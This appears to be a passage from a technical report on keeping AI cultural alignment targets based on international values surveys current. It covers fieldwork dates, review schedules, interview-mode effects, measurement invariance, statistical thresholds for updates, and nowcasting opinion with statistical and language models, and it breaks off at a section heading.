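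The WVS planned wave 8 fieldwork for 2024–2026 and hopes to cover more than 80 countries. The first surveys were in Canada and Thailand in early 2024. In its call for investigators, the World Values Survey (2025) named 17 more countries where fieldwork was under way or due to start soon, including Argentina, Bangladesh and the United States. Teams in Germany, Mexico and several other countries were still looking for funding. World Values Survey Indonesia has since carried out its survey.

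The European Values Study is at an earlier stage. It says its first country began fieldwork in December 2025. Its *Survey 2026* (2025) page, updated in October 2026, reports that several countries are in the field and many others are due to start in 2026 or 2027. In mid-November, the study still described its data as ending in 2020.

National results will arrive before the international files. King's College London's *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026) announces that one team will run both surveys in the UK in the same year and publish results early in 2027. About 5,500 people will answer the questions that the surveys share, roughly twice as many as will answer the questions in only one. A UK target will therefore need a separate sample size for each question.

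The European Values Study (EVS) and the World Values Survey (WVS) plan three files in their cooperation agreement (European Values Study, 2023): one for Europe, one for the rest of the world, and a combined file of shared questions. They will produce the combined file only after the separate ones, and the agreement gives no release dates. The EVS does not hold data back once they are ready, but the WVS may set its own embargo.

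The combined file will cover 2024–2028, so, like its predecessor, it will put answers from different years under one label. Canadian answers from 2024 could appear alongside European answers from 2027. Until the file is released, a developer who adopts national results as they are published could have Greek answers from 2025 next to Argentine answers from 2017. Anyone who updates the target one country at a time will need a fieldwork date for each country.

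### Setting a review date

A target's review date should depend on when people gave their answers. If every target were reviewed three years after adoption, Argentine answers from July 2017 that a developer adopted today would not be reviewed until December 2029, when they would be more than twelve years old.

One way to set the interval is to decide how much change is acceptable and divide it by the past rate of change:

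years until review = acceptable change ÷ average past change per year

In Bangladesh, opinion on army rule moved by a normalised distance of 0.252 between 1996 and 2018, or about 0.0115 a year. If a developer accepts a change of 0.05, the time between reviews is about 4.4 years. Counting from December 2018, the review was due in spring 2023 and is now more than three years late. Under this rule, a question whose answers had moved by only 0.03 over the same period could go more than 30 years without review, so the rule also needs a maximum time between reviews.

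The formula assumes that opinion will keep changing at its past average rate. That average can hide a sudden shift, or two movements that cancelled each other out. Developers should therefore bring the review forward after an event that could have changed people's answers, as the invasion did in Ukraine. They will need to judge which events justify this, because responding to every election or scandal would soon make reviews constant.

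A new data release is another reason to review a target. GESIS plans to publish preliminary results from the ISSP's 2025 survey on work in April 2027 and the final file in August, so a developer using the previous ISSP survey on work can schedule a review for September 2027. The WVS has no public release date for wave 8, so targets based on it need a fixed review deadline in addition to a review when the new data comes out.

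### What survey archives already record

Survey archives already have a standard for much of this information. The Data Documentation Initiative (DDI) provides a common format for describing surveys, and the Finnish Social Science Data Archive uses it for its European Values Study data.

The International Household Survey Network's survey catalogue gives Iran's World Values Survey record the identifier IRN_2020_WVS-W7_v01_M, which combines the country, fieldwork year, wave and version. The catalogue's DDI entry for a combined file from the World Values Survey (2013) lists the survey years as 1981–2008. It separately lists when the entry was created (March 2013) and last changed (June 2022).

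These entries describe surveys, so they don't show when an AI developer adopted a set of answers as a cultural alignment target or when the developer must review them. A developer can copy most of the record from the archive but has to add those two dates.

### What dating a target can achieve

Dating a target takes little work compared with running a new survey. Saha and colleagues' 408 questions and 72 countries could produce up to 29,376 records, but most of the details are the same for every question in a national survey. A developer can store the shared details once and add only the wording, answers and any differences in sample size for each question.

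Dates on the target let anyone reading an alignment score see how old the human answers are and check whether a better score came from a change to the model or a switch to a different survey. Without the fieldwork date, a developer could truthfully advertise a target "updated in December 2026" that contains Argentine opinions from July 2017.

The dates do not correct the answers or the model. Putting a year in a prompt barely improved models' accuracy, and a date stored in a separate file has no effect on what a model writes. Users may also ignore an old date if the score next to it is high.

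A recent date can mislead too. India has the newest answers in wave 7, but GESIS lists Hindi as the only interview language, so the survey probably missed people who speak no Hindi, including many in the south. A developer who ranked targets by date alone would put India's first in the wave.

A review date is useful only if missing it has a consequence. For example, a developer could stop publishing a country's alignment score once the date has passed, until someone has checked the target and recorded the decision. The developer might still keep the old answers because no newer survey exists, but readers would know this was deliberate.

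## Refreshing the target when a new survey wave arrives

A new survey wave almost always gives different figures from the stored target. Opinion may have changed, but the survey may have changed too, and two samples from an unchanged population differ by chance. Before adopting the new figures, a developer has to work out how much of the difference comes from a change in opinion.

The developer first matches the questions across waves, checks the wording and the interview mode, and tests whether the questions still measure the same thing. If the survey has changed, the developer then links the old series to the new one. Comparing the remaining difference with what chance would produce makes sense only after these steps. The developer then decides whether to update and publishes any revision beside the old version.

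### Matching the questions

Survey programmes rarely repeat a questionnaire in full. According to *EVS in a nutshell*, a page from FORS, which runs the European Values Study in Switzerland, two-thirds of the questions recur in each wave. For 2026, the study kept the questions behind its long time series and added a framework based on EU policy documents, covering areas such as the rule of law, non-discrimination and the welfare state.

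A new question about the rule of law has no earlier result, so it starts a new target rather than revising an old one. It may still affect answers to the old questions, since people may rate their confidence in the courts differently if they have just answered several questions about judges. The developer should therefore compare the order of the questions as well as their wording. The European Values Study's *Cooperation agreement* (2023) commits the study and the World Values Survey to jointly approving the order and wording of the questions they share. It also commits them to a common dictionary of variables before either releases data, which should make matching easier.

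*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* describes a more extensive revision, in which the European Social Survey (ESS), which has measured attitudes across Europe since 2002, replaced a 21-item scale with a 20-item one. Most items now have one sentence instead of two, and a single gender-neutral version replaces the gendered wording. The two scales cover broadly the same values, but a developer can't treat a reworded item as a repeat of the old one.

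### When a new interview mode looks like a change in values

The ESS also provides some of the best evidence on interview mode. Its first nine rounds used only face-to-face interviews. During the pandemic, nine countries switched to web and paper questionnaires for Round 10, while 22 continued to interview face to face. *Comparison of ESS rounds 9 and 10* (Lugtig, 2024) compared eight countries that switched with 20 that did not.

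Average trust in other people, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from about 5.0 to 4.5 in the countries that changed survey mode, but by only 0.06 in the others. Across 108 questions, the average shift was 0.11 standard deviations with a change of mode and 0.04 without one.

In the countries that switched to self-completion, the share of people who agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish rose from 72% to 81%. The normalised Wasserstein distance between the two rounds, calculated from the full range of answers, was 0.085. In Saha and colleagues' data, where many comparisons span decades, only about a fifth of answers had moved by 0.10 or more. People who filled in the questionnaire themselves also reported being less religious. Both shifts resemble the long-term drift towards secular and self-expression values, so a developer who expects that drift could easily mistake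 them for real change.

There are two likely explanations. People may answer more frankly, or at least differently, without an interviewer present. Web and paper surveys may also attract different people, in which case weights might correct the problem. To distinguish between them, the ESS randomly assigned samples in Britain and Finland to one mode or the other. Lugtig reports in *ESS round 10 mode experiments in Great Britain and Finland* (2024) that matching respondents on seven characteristics, including age, gender and education, removed only about 7% of the average difference. The groups may still have differed in ways the survey did not record, but weighting by the usual characteristics would not have corrected the series.

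Studies of sensitive topics also find that answers differ by survey mode. In *Responding as Expected?* (2026), Szeitl, Ságvári and Messing found that attitudes in Hungary to immigrants and to gay and lesbian people differed by mode even after reweighting. ESRA's conference programme *European Values Study and World Values Survey* (2025) summarises work by Melike Sarac and Ismet Koc on those two surveys. In six countries, including Germany and Great Britain, web and face-to-face respondents gave different answers about ethical norms even after the researchers controlled for personal characteristics.

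Much of a wave can still be used after a change of mode. In the British and Finnish experiments, answers to about 80% of questions shifted by less than 0.20 standard deviations. In the countries that switched modes between Rounds 9 and 10, Lugtig found almost no effect on the correlations between questions. Developers should check each question and be most careful with those on religion, sexuality, immigration and trust.

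### Testing whether the questions still measure the same thing

A question's meaning can change even if its wording and interview mode stay the same. Signing a petition took more effort before people could do it online, so the same "yes" may now indicate less interest in politics. Such a change would violate measurement invariance, which means that an answer reflects the same underlying attitude in different years, countries or interview modes.

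Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the standard test. It requires several questions that are supposed to measure one attitude, and it models the answer to each question as:

answer = ν + λη + ε

Here η is the person's underlying attitude, and the loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on it. The intercept ν is the answer's starting level, and ε is random error. Suppose the average attitude is 5 in both waves, with a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 1. The average answer is 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. If removing the interviewer raises the intercept to 1.5, the average answer rises to 5.5, although the average attitude has not changed.

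Invariance comes in three levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must be the same | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure the attitude | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average attitudes |

Researchers fit the model with and without each restriction and measure how much the restriction worsens the fit. By a common rule of thumb, a restriction fails if it lowers the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1, by more than about 0.01.

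A refresh that compares average scores between waves requires scalar invariance, but surveys often fail to reach even the weaker metric invariance. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* tested the ESS values questions on 374,565 respondents from 2002 to 2024. Of the 35 countries that had taken part more than once, only 17 reached metric invariance over time. In the other 18, a change in the average score is not reliable evidence that values changed.

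Researchers can loosen the test. Leitgöb and colleagues describe one method that allows small differences in every loading and intercept, and another that allows larger differences in a few. But no version of the test works on a single question, so for a target such as approval of army rule, the developer has to rely on checks of the wording, mode and question order, or on interviews in which people explain how they understood the question.

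### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Political scientists have argued since 2015 about whether WVS values pass these tests, and whether failing them matters. Much of the debate is about the emancipative values index, which averages 12 questions about personal autonomy, gender equality, freedom of choice in matters such as divorce, and political voice.

In 2015, Alemán and Woods reported that the questions behind this index, and those behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, did not relate to one another in the same way across countries. If so, people in two countries with the same score may hold different values. Sokolov (2015), in *Index of Emancipative Values*, criticised their test of the index because it used only four groups, three of which were single countries used to represent whole cultural regions. But in *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), Sokolov also found that the scale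 was not invariant across countries or cultural zones.

In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), a reply to Alemán and Woods, Welzel and Inglehart argued that a country's average can be meaningful even if its citizens' answers do not form a coherent pattern. They said researchers should judge an index by how well it relates to outside facts, such as how democratic a country is. On this view, the index resembles the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income because all three matter, not because they measure one hidden trait.

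Rudnev (2016) objected in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that a middling score then becomes ambiguous. It could come from tolerance of homosexuality, wanting children to be independent, or moderate support for both.

*Non-Invariance?* (2023), by Welzel, Inglehart and two co-authors, also argues that when nearly everyone in a country chooses the same end of a scale, their answers vary too little to correlate strongly with answers to other questions. A country in the middle of the scale will show stronger correlations even if people everywhere understand the questions identically. Failing the invariance test is therefore poor evidence that people in different countries understand the questions differently.

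Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that statistical models for ordered answer options can handle averages near the end of a scale. They also argued that the appeal to outside facts is circular, because comparing an index with democracy across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, maintained that they had proved the arithmetic effect mathematically.

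The critics have the stronger case when a developer is refreshing a target. Welzel and colleagues' arithmetic matters most when averages are far apart, as they are between Sweden and Nigeria. One country's averages in consecutive waves are usually much closer, so a failed test is harder to dismiss. A developer also can't use a link between the index and democracy to judge whether a small rise in one country is real.

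Sokolov also tested the index over time, using 218,592 respondents from WVS waves 3 to 6. Requiring equal loadings in every wave lowered the fit index from 0.902 to 0.887, which fails the rule of thumb. Letting some loadings vary lowered it only to 0.896, so a few unstable questions may cause much of the problem. A developer can avoid part of the dispute by storing each question's response distribution separately, because a combined index can hide which answers changed.

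### Linking the old series to the new one

The most reliable way to link two versions of a survey is to run both at once on random halves of the sample. The ESS is doing this in Round 12, which began in September 2025. Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026), in *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*, report that 28 of 31 countries are using face-to-face interviews for half the sample and self-completion for the rest. From Round 13, in 2027–28, every country will use self-completion.

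This "bridge" round lets a developer measure change without ever comparing one mode with the other. The following figures are invented:

| Round | Face to face (%) | Self-completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bridge | 60 | – |
| Bridge | 63 | 70 |
| After the bridge | – | 71 |

A direct comparison of the first and last rounds shows a rise of 11 points. Support rose by 3 points under the first survey mode and by 1 point under the second, so the linked change is 4 points. The other 7 points come from the switch between modes.

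The correction adds uncertainty because it depends on four estimates instead of two, and each half of the bridge sample is small. With 1,200 respondents per round and a typical survey design, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.1 points, compared with 2.4 for the direct comparison. Lugtig found that the largest mode effects were fairly consistent across countries, so a developer could reduce the uncertainty by pooling data from several countries to estimate the effect.

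A bridge helps only with the change it was designed for. The ESS introduced its reworded values scale in the same round, and a comparison of interview modes can't show how the new wording affected the answers.

In Switzerland, for example, a developer can compare waves without a new bridge. The 2026 European Values Study there is online only, whereas the 2017 survey used both online questionnaires and face-to-face interviews. Comparing the 2026 answers with only the 2017 online answers avoids mixing modes but leaves a smaller 2017 sample.

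Where no survey has used both versions, researchers can link series with a statistical model. *Modeling Public Opinion Over Time* (Kołczyńska and Bürkner, 2023) estimates one trend from several survey programmes, while allowing each programme to give consistently higher or lower results. It lets the boundaries between answers differ for each question, so the surveys need not share an answer scale. *Modeling Public Opinion Over Time and Space* (Kołczyńska, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) combines 13 programmes in this way to trace trust in state institutions in 27 European countries. But the model assumes that the trend moves because attitudes change, not because people interpret the questions differently. It can't establish that this assumption, called measurement invariance, holds.

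If none of these methods is credible for a question, the developer should start a new series and mark the break.

### Separating real change from sampling noise

Suppose support for a policy rises from 50% to 54% between two waves, each with 1,200 respondents. Surveys often interview several people in the same neighbourhood and weight some answers more heavily, which makes the results less precise than those of a simple random sample. The design effect measures this loss. With a design effect of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is:

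√(1.5 × (0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 1,200 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 1,200)) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 ± 4.9 points, from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 9, so the 4-point rise is not statistically distinguishable from no change. If the developer had ignored the design effect, the standard error would have been 2.04 points, and the same rise would have just passed the usual 5% test.

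A larger new sample helps only up to a point. If the new survey had 5,500 respondents, as planned for the shared questions in the UK, the standard error in this example would fall to about 1.9 points. Even an unlimited new sample couldn't bring it below 1.8, because the old survey's sample size is fixed.

Noise also affects the Wasserstein distance. Because the distance can't be negative, chance alone produces an average of about 0.02 for a two-option question in surveys like these, even when opinion has not moved. That is close to the 0.03 that Saha and colleagues use as the upper limit for "stable".

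The problem grows with the size of the target. A developer who makes 10,000 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about 500 false changes even if no opinions have changed. Saha and colleagues' audit was about that size. The false changes may also cluster by country, because all the questions in a national survey share one sample. If that sample happens to include too many religious people, dozens of answers could shift together and look like a religious revival.

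A much stricter test would prevent most of these errors. To keep the chance of even one false change below 5% across 10,000 comparisons, the developer could divide the significance threshold of 0.05 by 10,000. In the example above, support would then have to rise by about 11 points to count, so the developer would miss most real changes.

A more practical choice is to limit the share of accepted changes that are false. Suppose opinion has really moved on 2,000 of the 10,000 questions and the 5% test detects 80% of those changes. The developer would accept 1,600 real changes and 400 false ones, so a fifth of the updates would be wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tightens the test according to how many strong results appear, and can keep the expected share of false changes at a chosen level, such as 5%.

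### Choosing an update rule

Waiting to update the target leaves it out of date, while updating it often makes the model's behaviour and scores less stable, so an updating rule has to balance these two problems.

| Rule | Lag | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt every release | Only the survey's own delays | High: all the sampling noise enters the target |
| Update on a fixed calendar | Up to one full interval more | All changes arrive together on known dates |
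| Update beyond a threshold | Small changes may wait indefinitely | Few changes, but large ones |
| Adjust part of the way | Part of every change waits for later waves | Many small changes |

Updating the target with every release keeps it as current as possible, but it can cause changes that users notice for no good reason. If measured support for a view moves from 49% to 51% by chance, a model may switch from calling it a minority position to calling it the majority one. Two model versions released a few months apart may also be scored against different targets.

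**Fixed calendar.** A developer who updates the target every three years may wait almost three years to use a survey released the day after an update, and about 18 months on average if releases arrive at random. But all models tested between updates are measured against the same target. A fixed calendar doesn't filter out survey noise, so the developer still needs a way to decide which differences to adopt.

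**Threshold.** Suppose a developer ignores any change of less than 5 points. The rise from 50% to 54% leaves the target at 50%, and a further rise to 56% moves it by 6 points at once. The developer must compare each new result with the stored target, not with the previous wave. Otherwise, opinion could rise by 3 points in every wave without ever triggering an update.

A threshold also favours exaggerated results. If support for a view has really risen by 2 points and the threshold is 5, only a survey that overstates the rise can trigger an update. Setting the threshold is partly a political decision, because it determines whose changes of opinion lead to an update.

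**Partial adjustment.** The developer moves the target some fraction k of the way to the new result:

new target = old target + k × (new result − old target)

With k = 0.5, the rise from 50% to 54% moves the target to 52%. This halves the effect of noise, but it also makes the target slower to reflect real change. If opinion rises by 8 points and stays there, the target is still 4 points behind after one wave and 2 points behind after two. The European Values Study runs every nine years, so a target based on it would wait that long between the first correction and the second.

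The right fraction k depends on how much opinion usually moves between waves. In the example, each survey result has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If opinion on similar questions typically moves by 5 points between waves, the standard statistical formula for combining old and new evidence gives k = 0.90 and a target of 53.6%. If it typically moves by 1 point, k is 0.57 and the target is 52.3%.

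This calculation is a reason not to keep the old figure automatically when a change fails a significance test. The rise from 50% to 54% is not statistically significant, but 53.6% is still a better estimate of present opinion than 50%. A developer who wants to describe a country accurately should therefore adopt most of the new result when the waves are years apart and the survey method has not changed. A developer who uses the target to shape a model's behaviour has more reason to adjust slowly, because users have to deal with each reversal.

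### Countries and questions that miss a wave

An update rule can't refresh a country's target if the country has no new survey. The European Values Study covered 47 countries in 2008 but only 37 in 2017, according to FORS. Switzerland took part in 1990 and then not again until 2008, so its target would have had no new data for 18 years.

The usual solution is to carry the old result forward. For example, *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a *Journal of Democracy* analysis of value change, uses the most recent survey result available for each country in each year. This fills the gaps, but it makes a country appear stable until its next survey and then appear to change all at once.

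Updating the targets for only some countries can create false differences between them. Suppose support for a policy was 40% in two neighbouring countries in 2017 and rose to 48% in both by 2026, but only one took part in the new wave. The refreshed targets would show an 8-point gap that does not exist. A model that described both countries correctly would score lower on the one with the old target.

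Gaps can affect questions as well as countries. Under the cooperation agreement, most European countries will use the European Values Study questionnaire in the coming wave, so questions that appear only in the World Values Survey (WVS) will normally be asked outside Europe. The agreement encourages European teams to give each questionnaire to half the sample, with at least 1,200 people in each half, but national teams decide whether to do so. A target based on a WVS-only question could therefore have new answers for Argentina but none for much of Europe.

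Developers can still refresh each country as its data arrive, as long as they compare countries using surveys from similar years. They should also report two average scores, one for all countries and one for the countries that have new data. If a model improves only on the second score, its progress in the other countries may not show because their targets are old.

### Publishing the revision beside the old version

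The developer should keep the old target unchanged and publish the new one next to it, with the difference and its margin of error for each question. Each revision should have a short label with the reason for it, such as a measured change in opinion, a change of interview mode or a corrected data file. Records without a new survey need a label too, so that readers don't mistake missing data for stable opinion.

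Keeping both versions makes it possible to compare models fairly. In this invented example, a developer releases a new model and refreshes the target at the same time:

| | Score on old target | Score on new target |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| New model | 0.84 | 0.86 |

If the developer publishes only each model's score on the target that was current at its release, both figures are 0.86, and the new model seems no better than the old one. But the new model scores 0.06 higher than the old one on the new target and slightly lower on the old target, as one would expect if its answers have shifted with a real change in opinion.

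Filling in the whole table requires the old model's answers, but the developer may have retired that model by the time the next survey wave arrives. Evaluators should save each model's response distributions along with its scores, so that they can score a retired model against any later target that uses the same questions.

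## Estimating present opinion between survey waves

Until a new survey wave arrives, a developer can keep the old target or use a nowcast to estimate how far opinion has moved since the last one. Political scientists make nowcasts with statistical models that treat opinion as a hidden level that drifts from year to year, and each survey as a measurement of it with some error. More recently, researchers have used language models to predict what a survey would have found. The statistical models are the safer choice today, but both methods work much better with recent answers from real people.

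### What goes into a nowcast

Other surveys are usually the most useful source. If a country's last WVS interviews took place in 2018, an election study or a newspaper poll may have asked a similar question since then. But two surveys can disagree even when they ask about the same thing in the same year. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) matched questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American opinion since 1972, with questions from polls by Gallup, Pew, CBS and others. In 579 cases where both sources covered a question in the same year, the shares who agreed differed by an average of 11.2 percentage points. Software did the matching, so some pairs may have differed in wording. Even so, a developer who simply added the latest poll to an old series could record a large change in opinion that never took place.

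Online panels, groups of people who regularly answer surveys over the internet, can give results within days. But panels that accept volunteers may attract people who don't represent the population, and some respondents may be fake. Population data, such as census counts by age and education, show how a country's make-up has changed since the last survey, but they don't include opinions.

Text from news sites and social media is the most recent source and the hardest to interpret. Kim and Lee warn that researchers can't rely on it without checking it against surveys, partly because the people who post online don't represent the population. A burst of posts about immigration may come from a small group, or from people whose views have not changed. Such a burst can suggest that a question needs a new poll, but it is weaker evidence of what the poll would find.

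### A statistical model of hidden opinion

*Estimating Smooth Country–Year Panels of Public Opinion* (Claassen 2018) develops a model for countries with patchy survey data and applies it to support for democracy. A Stan tutorial (Stan is a programming language for statistics) explains a version that uses 4,536 national results from 16 survey projects, covering 162 countries and territories between 1988 and 2020.

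The model starts with the number of answers. If n people answer a question and x of them give the pro-democratic answer, then:

x ~ Binomial(n, π)

The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability π. It accounts for sampling error. In Albania in 2002, 803 of 1,000 respondents gave the pro-democratic answer to a question about army rule, but a different 1,000 people would have produced a slightly different total.

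Surveys also differ for reasons other than sampling, such as translation. The model therefore lets π vary around an expected share η:

π ~ Beta(φη, φ(1 − η))

The beta distribution produces values between 0 and 1, and a smaller φ lets them stray further from η.

The next step connects the expected share to the country's hidden level of support for democracy, θ:

η = logit⁻¹(λ + δ + γθ), where logit⁻¹(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

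The logit⁻¹ function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Each question has its own difficulty, λ, which is high if people readily give the pro-democratic answer. Its slope, γ, measures how strongly the answers respond to θ. δ adjusts a question for a particular country, because a question about military government has different connotations where the army has ruled.

In Albania in 2002, about 92% of respondents gave the pro-democratic answer to a question about democracy, but only 75% did so on a question about rule by a strong leader. Invented values of λ = 2.4 for the democracy question and 1.1 for the leader question reproduce both figures if the slope is 1 and the other terms are 0. If θ rises by 0.5, the pro-democratic share rises by 3 points on the democracy question and 8 points on the leader question. The model can attribute both increases to the same change in opinion.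 It also prevents a country that switches from the democracy question to the leader question from appearing to lose 17 points of support.

Finally, the model links each year to the one before:

θ(this year) ~ Normal(θ(last year), σ²)

Each year's level is the previous year's level plus a random step of typical size σ, which is as likely to go up as down. Because of this random walk, a survey from 2015 also provides some information about 2014 and 2016.

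The software estimates all the unknown quantities together and gives a range of plausible values for each country and year. Treating the midpoint of that range as exact can be a serious mistake, and doing so has contributed to a dispute over whether public support helps democracies survive.

Claassen used the best of six such models to predict held-back survey results, and the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points. That is accurate enough to trace broad trends. But on a yes-or-no question, 6 points equals a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.06, and many of the changes a target should reflect are no larger than that. The model also reduces every question to two answers, so it can't supply the full response distribution for a question with four.

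*Modeling Dynamic Comparative Public Opinion* (Solt, 2020) extends this approach with a model and software that fit the data better than earlier versions and estimate more of the quantities researchers want to study. But a better fit to past surveys doesn't guarantee a better estimate of present opinion.

*Dynamic Estimation of Latent Opinion Using a Hierarchical Group-Level IRT Model* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2015) estimates opinion for each demographic or geographic group. For groups with few respondents, it also uses data from other groups and neighbouring years. It then weights the group estimates by each group's size in the population. The paper applies this method to estimate how liberal each US state's citizens were on policy in every year from 1972 to 2012.

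Reweighting can update a nowcast with new population data without a new poll. Suppose 60% of graduates and 35% of other adults support a policy. If graduates make up 30% of adults, national support is 42.5%. If their share rises to 40% and support within each group stays the same, national support rises to 45%. The correction works only for characteristics that the census or a similar source records. It also assumes that survey respondents resemble the rest of their group.

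### Updating an old figure with a new poll

An invented example shows the arithmetic, using percentages instead of the hidden scale. A 2018 survey finds 40% support for a policy, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Opinion on similar questions typically drifts by 1.5 points a year. Yearly steps partly cancel out, so their squares add up rather than the steps themselves. By 2026 the standard error is:

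√(1.8² + 8 × 1.5²) ≈ 4.6 points

Under a random walk, opinion is as likely to have fallen as risen, so without new data the best estimate for 2026 is still 40%. This is the same figure as carrying the old answer forward, but with a wider margin of error.

A new poll then finds 48% support. Its sampling error is 1.8 points, and the developer allows another 2.4 points for differences in wording and method between the two surveys. Together these give a total error of √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3 points. The weight on the new poll depends on the two errors:

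weight = 4.6² ÷ (4.6² + 3²) ≈ 0.70

new estimate = 40 + 0.70 × (48 − 40) ≈ 45.6%

new standard error = √(1 ÷ (1 ÷ 4.6² + 1 ÷ 3²)) ≈ 2.5 points

| | Support (%) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 survey | 40 | 1.8 | 36.5–43.5 |
| 2026, before the poll | 40 | 4.6 | 31.0–49.0 |
| New poll alone | 48 | 3.0 | 42.1–53.9 |
| 2026, combined | 45.6 | 2.5 | 40.7–50.5 |

This is the same partial adjustment that a developer can use when a new survey wave arrives, with the fraction k set at 0.70.

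The result depends on how much drift and polling error the developer assumes. If they assumed a drift of 0.5 points a year instead of 1.5, the estimate would be 42.9%. If they counted only the poll's sampling error, it would be 46.9%, with a standard error of 1.7. Even the allowance of 2.4 points may be far too small, given the 11-point average gap between the GSS and other polls. More polls from the same company wouldn't solve this, because they would probably share the same wording and kind of respondents.

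### Shocks, reversals and countries with little data

A random walk with small steps adapts slowly to a sudden change. Suppose a country is polled every year, with a total error of 3 points in each poll, and the assumed drift is again 1.5 points. After several years, the model gives each new poll a weight of about 0.39. If a crisis then raises support by 10 points at once, the estimate rises by 3.9 points after the first poll, 6.3 after the second and 7.7 after the third. The model treats most of the jump as polling error, because a 10-point step is extremely unlikely under the assumed drift.

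When polls are frequent, each one can therefore move a nowcast less. In the earlier example, the eight-year gap left so much uncertainty that the new poll received a weight of 0.70. A developer can allow a larger step in a year with a war or an economic collapse, but then has to decide which events justify one.

Reversals cause a different problem if a developer adds a trend to the basic random walk, which has no preferred direction. The trend keeps the estimate moving as it did between past waves. If support rose by 2 points a year until 2018 and then fell by 1 point a year, a nowcast for 2026 that extended the old trend would be 24 points too high, while the unchanged 2018 figure would be 8 points too high. Daryani and colleagues found such reversals, so this is a realistic possibility.

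Countries with few surveys gain least. The Stan tutorial drops every country with data from only one year, which leaves 144 of 162, and its estimates for each remaining country begin only with that country's first survey. Where data are sparse, the model relies more on response patterns from other countries, so the estimate may look complete but contain little local information.

### Missing years and questions nobody has asked

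Language models might help because they can use the meaning of a question, whereas the statistical models treat each question as a label. Kim and Lee tested this on two tasks. In "retrodiction", the language model fills in answers for a year when the survey omitted a question it had asked in other years. In "unasked opinion prediction", the language model has no survey answers to the question from any year.

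The program uses a language model, Alpaca-7B, to turn the wording of each question into a list of numbers. It also learns a list for each respondent and each survey year from 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 GSS questions between 1972 and 2021. It uses these lists to calculate the probability that a person would agree with a question. Survey weights then turn the individual probabilities into a national estimate.

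| Measure | Missing year | Question never asked |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for individual answers | 0.862 | 0.701 |
| Correlation with real national shares | above 0.98 | 0.68 |
| National shares within 5 points | 73.6% | 17.5% |

The AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of agreeing to a random person who agreed than to a random person who disagreed. Guessing would score 0.5. For questions with no earlier answers, the program predicts individuals' responses much better than guessing would, but its national estimates are too inaccurate to use as a target.

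A nowcast most resembles the cases in which the missing year comes after every year with known answers. The average error in those cases was 4.9 points, compared with 3.4 when the missing year fell between two known ones. In one case, the GSS stopped asking in the 1990s whether people favoured busing children to desegregate schools, but the program's estimate for 2019 closely matched a Gallup poll from that year.

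This success depends on the program having respondents' answers to other questions in the same survey. It can use those answers to estimate responses to a question that a current survey left out. For example, it might help if a European country takes part in a new wave without the questions that only the WVS asks. It can't estimate opinion in a year when nobody conducted a survey.

Simple methods also do well on questions with a long history. Fitting a separate curve to each question's past results gave an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the language-model program. The program had a lower error than the curves, 4.7 points against 5.5, when the GSS had asked a question in only two of the available years. It could also handle questions with a single year of data, which make up most of the GSS and have too little data to fit a trend.

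Kim and Lee also compared their estimates with outside polls from years when the GSS had not asked the question. The average error was 12.0 points, close to the 11.2-point gap between the GSS and such polls when both had actual responses. But the study covers only the United States and reduces every question to two options. The predictions were also less accurate for racial minorities, people with low incomes or little education, and people without strong party loyalties.

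### Training a language model on survey results

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models directly on response distributions. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 Pew Research Center questions for training and 133 GSS questions for testing. The model receives a question and a description of a group, such as people living in the South, and learns to reproduce that group's answers.

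On the GSS questions, training made the Wasserstein distance from the real answers 39–42% lower than with the best alternative method. For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Resampling the real respondents produces a distance of 0.033 by chance alone, so training removed about half of the avoidable error. This is good evidence that what a model learns from one organisation's surveys can carry over to another's.

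The evidence that a model trained on survey data can estimate present opinion is weaker. Most of the Pew surveys in a second test were older than those in the training data, and Suh and colleagues leave open whether their approach captures changes over time.

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) used earlier waves and news events to predict answers in WVS wave 7. They grouped Chinese and American respondents by sex, age, education and income, and predicted each group's most common answers. On questions asked in all three waves, Qwen3-14B scored 59.8 out of 100 for the Chinese groups when given only their characteristics, 71.2 after training on earlier answers, and 81.8 with relevant news events added.

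These gains are hard to interpret because the results include no comparison with a baseline that repeats each group's previous answer. That baseline could do well, since the most common answer often stays the same even when opinion shifts. The wave 7 results were also public before developers trained some of the models, so the training data may have included them.

The choice of news events strongly affected the score. Without the extra training, Qwen3-14B scored 67.3 for the Chinese groups with no events, 72.2 with three relevant ones and 49.6 with three random ones. Adding poorly chosen news can therefore make a nowcast worse, so someone has to decide which events are relevant.

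### Can language models track opinion?

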